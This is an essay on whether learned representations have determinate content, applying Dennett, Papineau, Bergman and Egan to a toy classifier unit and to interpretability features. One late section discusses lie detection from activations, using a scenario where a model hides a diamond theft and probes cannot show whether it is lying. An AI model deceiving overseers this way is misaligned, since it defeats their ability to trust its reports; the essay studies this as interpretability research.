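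Even real similarity may not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, which suggests that some of the similarity comes from their shared design. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, but *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a distribution isn't a representation that networks could share, so their account doesn't make clear what representations are supposed to converge on.

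Using convergence to label individual features also has a more basic problem. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that we can't assess the hypothesis until we specify what we are comparing and which differences we are ignoring. Suppose r and s measure how red and how square a figure is. One network has two units with activations r and s, and another has two units with activations (r + s)/√2 and (s − r)/√2. The second pair is a rotation of the first, so any two inputs are equally similar in both networks, even when the inputs are crossed. CKA and nearest-neighbour agreement are therefore perfect, although no unit in one network responds to the same variable as a unit in the other.

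Comparing individual neurons avoids this problem. Huh and colleagues cite Dravid and colleagues (2023), who found "Rosetta Neurons" that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. But if many networks trained on the red squares and blue circles had units that followed colour, this might only reflect a shared bias towards easy cues. Networks with other senses might not have that bias. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, so networks for sight and touch could both learn "square" but not "red".

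## The view that no fact settles the content

Suppose that either colour or shape is enough to activate the classifier's unit, and that the labels came from two folders of images. Then neither the unit's causes, nor its training, nor its use clearly favours red over square. One response is to keep looking for something that does, and another is to accept that the unit has no single content. Several philosophers accept this about some representations, but they mean different things by it.

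### No deeper fact

Dennett (1990) argues in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* that interpreting texts, tools, organs and behaviour is the same kind of task. We assume the thing does its job reasonably well and ask which job that would be. The Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck, was almost certainly a model of the planets, because its wheels turn at the right rates for a good one. This method excludes most proposals, but it can leave several that are equally good. Dennett denies that some further fact must decide between them.

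On this view, looking inside a system would not settle what it represents. While umpiring a baseball game, Dennett once gave the hand signal for "out" while shouting "safe", and couldn't say which he had meant. A perfect brain scan might find a record of an intention, but someone would have to interpret that record too, and it might contain both intentions. Similarly, finding more units in the classifier that match red wouldn't help, because on the training images they would also match square.

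In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), Dennett discusses a vending machine that was built to detect US quarters but also accepts a Panamanian coin, the quarter-balboa. In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake. If someone moves the machine to Panama to detect quarter-balboas, accepting a US quarter becomes the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. The content of the classifier's unit depended on current use in the same way on Nanay's theory, which was a problem for it. Dennett accepts this dependence on current use. He thinks we can't make sense of functions until we stop assuming that there must be one right answer to what a thing is for, and he draws the same conclusion about what a thing means.

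### Papineau's change of mind

David Papineau took a narrower view, arguing in 1998 that only creatures with beliefs and desires have states with definite contents. A desire is for one result in a long chain. Someone who wants only to hold an ice cream gets what they want even if they never eat it. The belief that guides their action then represents whatever has to be true for the action to produce that result. A frog seems to have no such desires. When it catches a fly, it normally swallows it, digests it and perhaps has more offspring as a result, but no desire singles out one of these results as the aim.

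Papineau, in *Is Representation Rife?*, is less sure that only desires can single out a result. He suggests that content may be relative to a larger system. The frog's signal could mean "fly" for the system that catches prey, "stomach-filler" for the larger system that also swallows it, and "nutrient source" for the still larger one that also digests it.

By the time of *Teleosemantics* (2016), Papineau no longer held that the content of the frog's signal is indeterminate. The system that catches and swallows prey has a prey-catching system as one of its parts. We find the signal only when we divide that part further, so the signal belongs directly to the prey-catching system and only indirectly to the larger ones. Using Neander's idea that each part has its own function, Papineau concludes that the prey-catching system's function is to catch flying insects and that the signal represents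 a flying insect.

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, objects that no other part of the frog makes sure that the insects aren't poisonous. Dividing the frog into systems therefore doesn't explain why the content is "flying insect" and not "flying insect that isn't poisonous". The classifier has a similar problem, because red and square are properties of the same image rather than successive effects like catching, swallowing and digesting. Finding the part of the network that uses the unit may show that the unit's own job is to raise the score for label 1, but not whether it should do this for red images or for square ones.

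### Indeterminacy within limits

Bergman defends what he calls indeterminacy realism, the view that some representations really are indeterminate, so a theory isn't defective just because it implies this. He first compares these representations to vague words. "Bald" has no exact number of hairs at which it stops applying, but people communicate well with it, and it is clearly wrong for someone with a full head of hair. Kripke's argument about plus and quus is much more destructive, because if it succeeded, no future use of a word would be wrong.

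According to Bergman, the frog's state is more like the word "bald". Its possible contents are limited to conditions that help explain why earlier frogs succeeded. These include the presence of a small, dark, moving thing, a fly, or food, but not of a distant helicopter.

This comparison shows only that such indeterminacy could be acceptable. To argue that it is real, Bergman points out that philosophers disagree even about which content a good theory should assign to the frog's state. Some, like Neander, want content to reflect what an animal can tell apart, and others, like Millikan, want it to make sense of the animal's behaviour. He thinks the best explanation is that both sides have identified a real condition on the state, and that the state has several contents.

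Donald Davidson had defended a different kind of indeterminacy, in which several interpretations describe the same state of mind equally well and each is complete. On Bergman's view, an interpretation that mentions only one of the contents is incomplete.

Artiga notes a difficulty for this explanation. People may disagree about whether certain neurons represent prey, a flying insect or a black dot, but they are reluctant to say that the neurons represent all of these. The disagreement might just mean that some people are wrong.

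### Why human beliefs might escape

If the same reasoning made all human beliefs indeterminate, most philosophers would reject it. Bergman argues that it doesn't, because beliefs have many causes and many uses.

Suppose a frog could learn to ignore small dark things after hearing the pop of a pellet gun. It seems more accurate to say that its state represented flies or food all along, and that the frog has become better at recognising them. If the state represented small dark things, the frog would have learned to miss some of them, even though it now feeds itself better. This argument builds on Dretske's earlier one about creatures that keep learning new cues.

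The different ways a representation is used can narrow its content further. A belief that there is milk in the fridge might lead someone to open the fridge, leave milk off a shopping list or offer a guest coffee. These actions succeed under different conditions, but all of them normally depend on there being milk in the fridge, so the belief's content is that there is milk in the fridge.

Bergman calls this argument somewhat impressionistic. He also mentions Peter Schulte's suggestion that the content of the frog's state might change as the frog learns, in which case the state needn't have represented flies all along.

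The classifier's unit is more like an ordinary frog than a person, because its weights are frozen and it contributes to only one decision. A feature in a language model can have many causes and contribute to many tasks, so the case that it has a definite content is stronger. But having many uses doesn't settle which of two variables the feature represents if both explain success equally well in every use.

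### Several contents with different scores

In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) no longer relies on vagueness. The acceptable ways of making "tall" precise have no sharp boundary, whereas his theory gives each representation a definite set of contents, which he calls its indeterminacy profile. A condition belongs to this set if it must hold for the representation to be related to the world in the same way that earlier representations of its kind were when they succeeded.

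Suppose the classifier's unit responds only to colour, and someone assigned the labels by shape. In training, an image had to be red to activate the unit and square to have label 1. Both conditions therefore belong to the profile, along with "red and square", which combines them, and "red or square", which follows from either.

Bergman suggests adding two scores for each content, based on an analysis by Martínez. One measures how well the state indicates the condition, and the other measures how well the condition explains the success of the resulting behaviour. The table applies this to equal numbers of red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. The classifier outputs label 1 whenever the unit is active, and the output is right if the image shows a square.

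| Candidate | How often it holds when the unit is active | How often the output is then right |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 100% | 50% |
| Square | 50% | 100% |
| Red and square | 50% | 100% |
| Red or square | 100% | 50% |

The first score is higher for red, which is the content according to Neander's theory, and the second is higher for square, the content according to Millikan's. On the training images alone, all eight scores would be 100%. Even with crossed images, red scores the same as "red or square", because the scores cover only images that activate the unit. The unit's failure to respond to blue squares distinguishes these two.

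The profile may also contain too much. A particular pattern of light on the frog's retina was part of every past success, but few philosophers think the frog represents its own retina. Bergman leaves open whether to accept such contents or change the theory to exclude them. Other candidates resemble grue, such as "an insect before time t or a pellet after it". He excludes these by distinguishing natural from artificial resemblance, so his theory still depends partly on naturalness.

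### Content chosen for a purpose

Scientists usually mention only one content for a state, which is odd if it has several. To explain this, Bergman borrows from the philosopher Frances Egan. As he reports her view, researchers say that a state represents something as a tool to guide their understanding of a system, not as an attempt to capture an objective fact about the state.

Bergman agrees that a researcher's purpose affects which content they mention, which helps him answer the point about the neurons. But he thinks all the contents are real. The two views therefore differ about a unit that nobody has studied. Bergman thinks it already has all its contents, while Egan's view seems to imply that it has causes, responses and effects, but no content for anyone to discover.

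Suppose one researcher labels the classifier's unit "red" and another labels it "square". Bergman could say each has given part of the truth. Egan could say each label is useful for a different purpose. For Dennett, if both interpretations make equally good sense of the unit, no further fact makes one of them the correct one.

### Pluralism in interpretability

Williams and colleagues doubt that every network has one true decomposition, so they recommend a related attitude called explanatory pluralism. They think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. The best decomposition for controlling outputs may not be the best one for detecting deception.

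Suppose a layer distinguishes three colours and three shapes. An interpreter could describe it with six elements, one for each colour and each shape, or with nine, one for each combination. The six-element description may be better for predicting how the network will respond to a combination absent from its training data, while the nine-element description may be convenient for testing each known combination separately.

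This is pluralism about vehicles. Someone could accept it and still think each of the six elements has exactly one content. Williams and colleagues treat what fixes content as a separate question.

A more basic doubt is whether networks consist of features with fixed meanings. Researchers usually label a feature once for the whole network, but it may do different things in different circuits. In one circuit it might indicate whether a noun is singular or plural, even though the texts that activate it most suggest a narrower label. Another feature might work like a loop counter in a program and match no property of the input or output. To label such features, a researcher would have to understand the circuits that use them.

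Some of a network's abilities may not depend on any feature that represents them. A chess program, for example, can choose a move by searching many possible continuations without any internal item that represents why the move is good. If a network pursued a goal in a similar way, a complete list of its features might not reveal the goal.

These doubts don't imply that every feature's content is indeterminate. A feature could have one definite content in one circuit and a different definite content in another. The content of the red-and-square unit, however, may be indeterminate even within a single circuit.

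### Whether the unit can still be wrong

Accepting indeterminacy makes it harder to say when a feature is wrong. If no fact settles whether the unit represents red or square, then nothing settles whether its activation on a red circle is a mistake. But the possibility of error was one of the main reasons to say that the unit represents anything.

This matters for detecting lies from a model's activations. Williams and colleagues explain that philosophers usually define lying as asserting something false that the speaker doesn't believe. Suppose a thief has stolen the diamond and tampered with the camera, and a model says that the diamond is safe. Researchers have labelled one of the model's internal states, T, as "true", and T is active for that statement. If T represents truth, it is wrong here, and the model may be honestly mistaken. But the model could be lying if T represents what people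 would judge true, because T would then be correct. If there is no fact about which of these T represents, comparing T with the model's answer can't show whether the model is lying.

Bergman replies that correctness can come in degrees and in different respects. The unit's activation on a red circle is correct about colour and incorrect about shape, while activation on a blue circle would be incorrect under all four candidates. He answers the objection that truth doesn't come in degrees by saying that one representation might correspond to several propositions, each of which is simply true or false. For the red circle, "this is red" is true and "this is square" is false.

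This is enough for a developer who wants to sort blocks by shape, because the developer can choose the standard. It is less helpful for a lie detector, which must track what the model itself represents as true, and the important cases are those where truth and human judgement differ.

Another reply is that people may not need to know what T represents to use it to detect theft. Researchers could stage thefts that a group of judges can't detect. If T changes when the diamond disappears, while the judges still think it is safe, T could help reveal a theft whatever it represents. If T doesn't change, it is no use for this purpose, even if there is a good argument that it represents truth. However, these tests show only how T responds to thefts that researchers know how to stage.

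Indeterminacy may also be less common in systems capable of deception. Deceiving someone requires an intention, and usually beliefs, so such a system's states are likely to have many uses. If a model used T both to answer questions and to direct a robot guarding the diamond, the robot's success would depend on where the diamond was, not on what anyone thought. That would be a reason to say that T represents truth, which we would lack if the model only gave answers for people to approve.

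Belief itself may be a matter of degree. Williams and colleagues discuss Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal of four requirements for a language model's state to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a state can meet these requirements to varying degrees. On that view, there might also be borderline cases of lying.

### What an accurate label would say

On this view, researchers claim too much if they label the unit "red" after studying only red squares and blue circles. A more accurate label would list the candidates that the tests haven't separated, the sensitivities they have measured, and the data they used. The table gives an invented example for a unit that responds only to colour.

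| | Before testing crossed images | After testing crossed images |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates not separated | red; square; red and square; red or square | red; high red pixel values |
| Effect of changing blue to red | not measured separately | +1.0 for squares, +1.0 for circles |
| Effect of changing circle to square | not measured separately | 0.0 for red figures, 0.0 for blue figures |
| Data | 500 red squares, 500 blue circles | 250 of each combination, all in daylight |

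Reporting each effect separately is important because the effect of colour can depend on the shape, as it does for the AND unit. An average of 0.5 would make that unit seem to respond weakly to colour whatever the shape.

The second column lists candidates for what the unit responds to. Testing with yellow or white figures would help distinguish the two that remain. But the tests don't rule out "square" as a content in Millikan's sense, because that depends on how someone assigned the training labels. If the researcher knows that those labels came from a rule about shape, the unit's description should include that too.

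An entry like this for every feature in a large dictionary would be tedious to read. "Red" can still be used as a short name, as long as people can look up the full entry before they call the unit's response to a red circle correct or mistaken.
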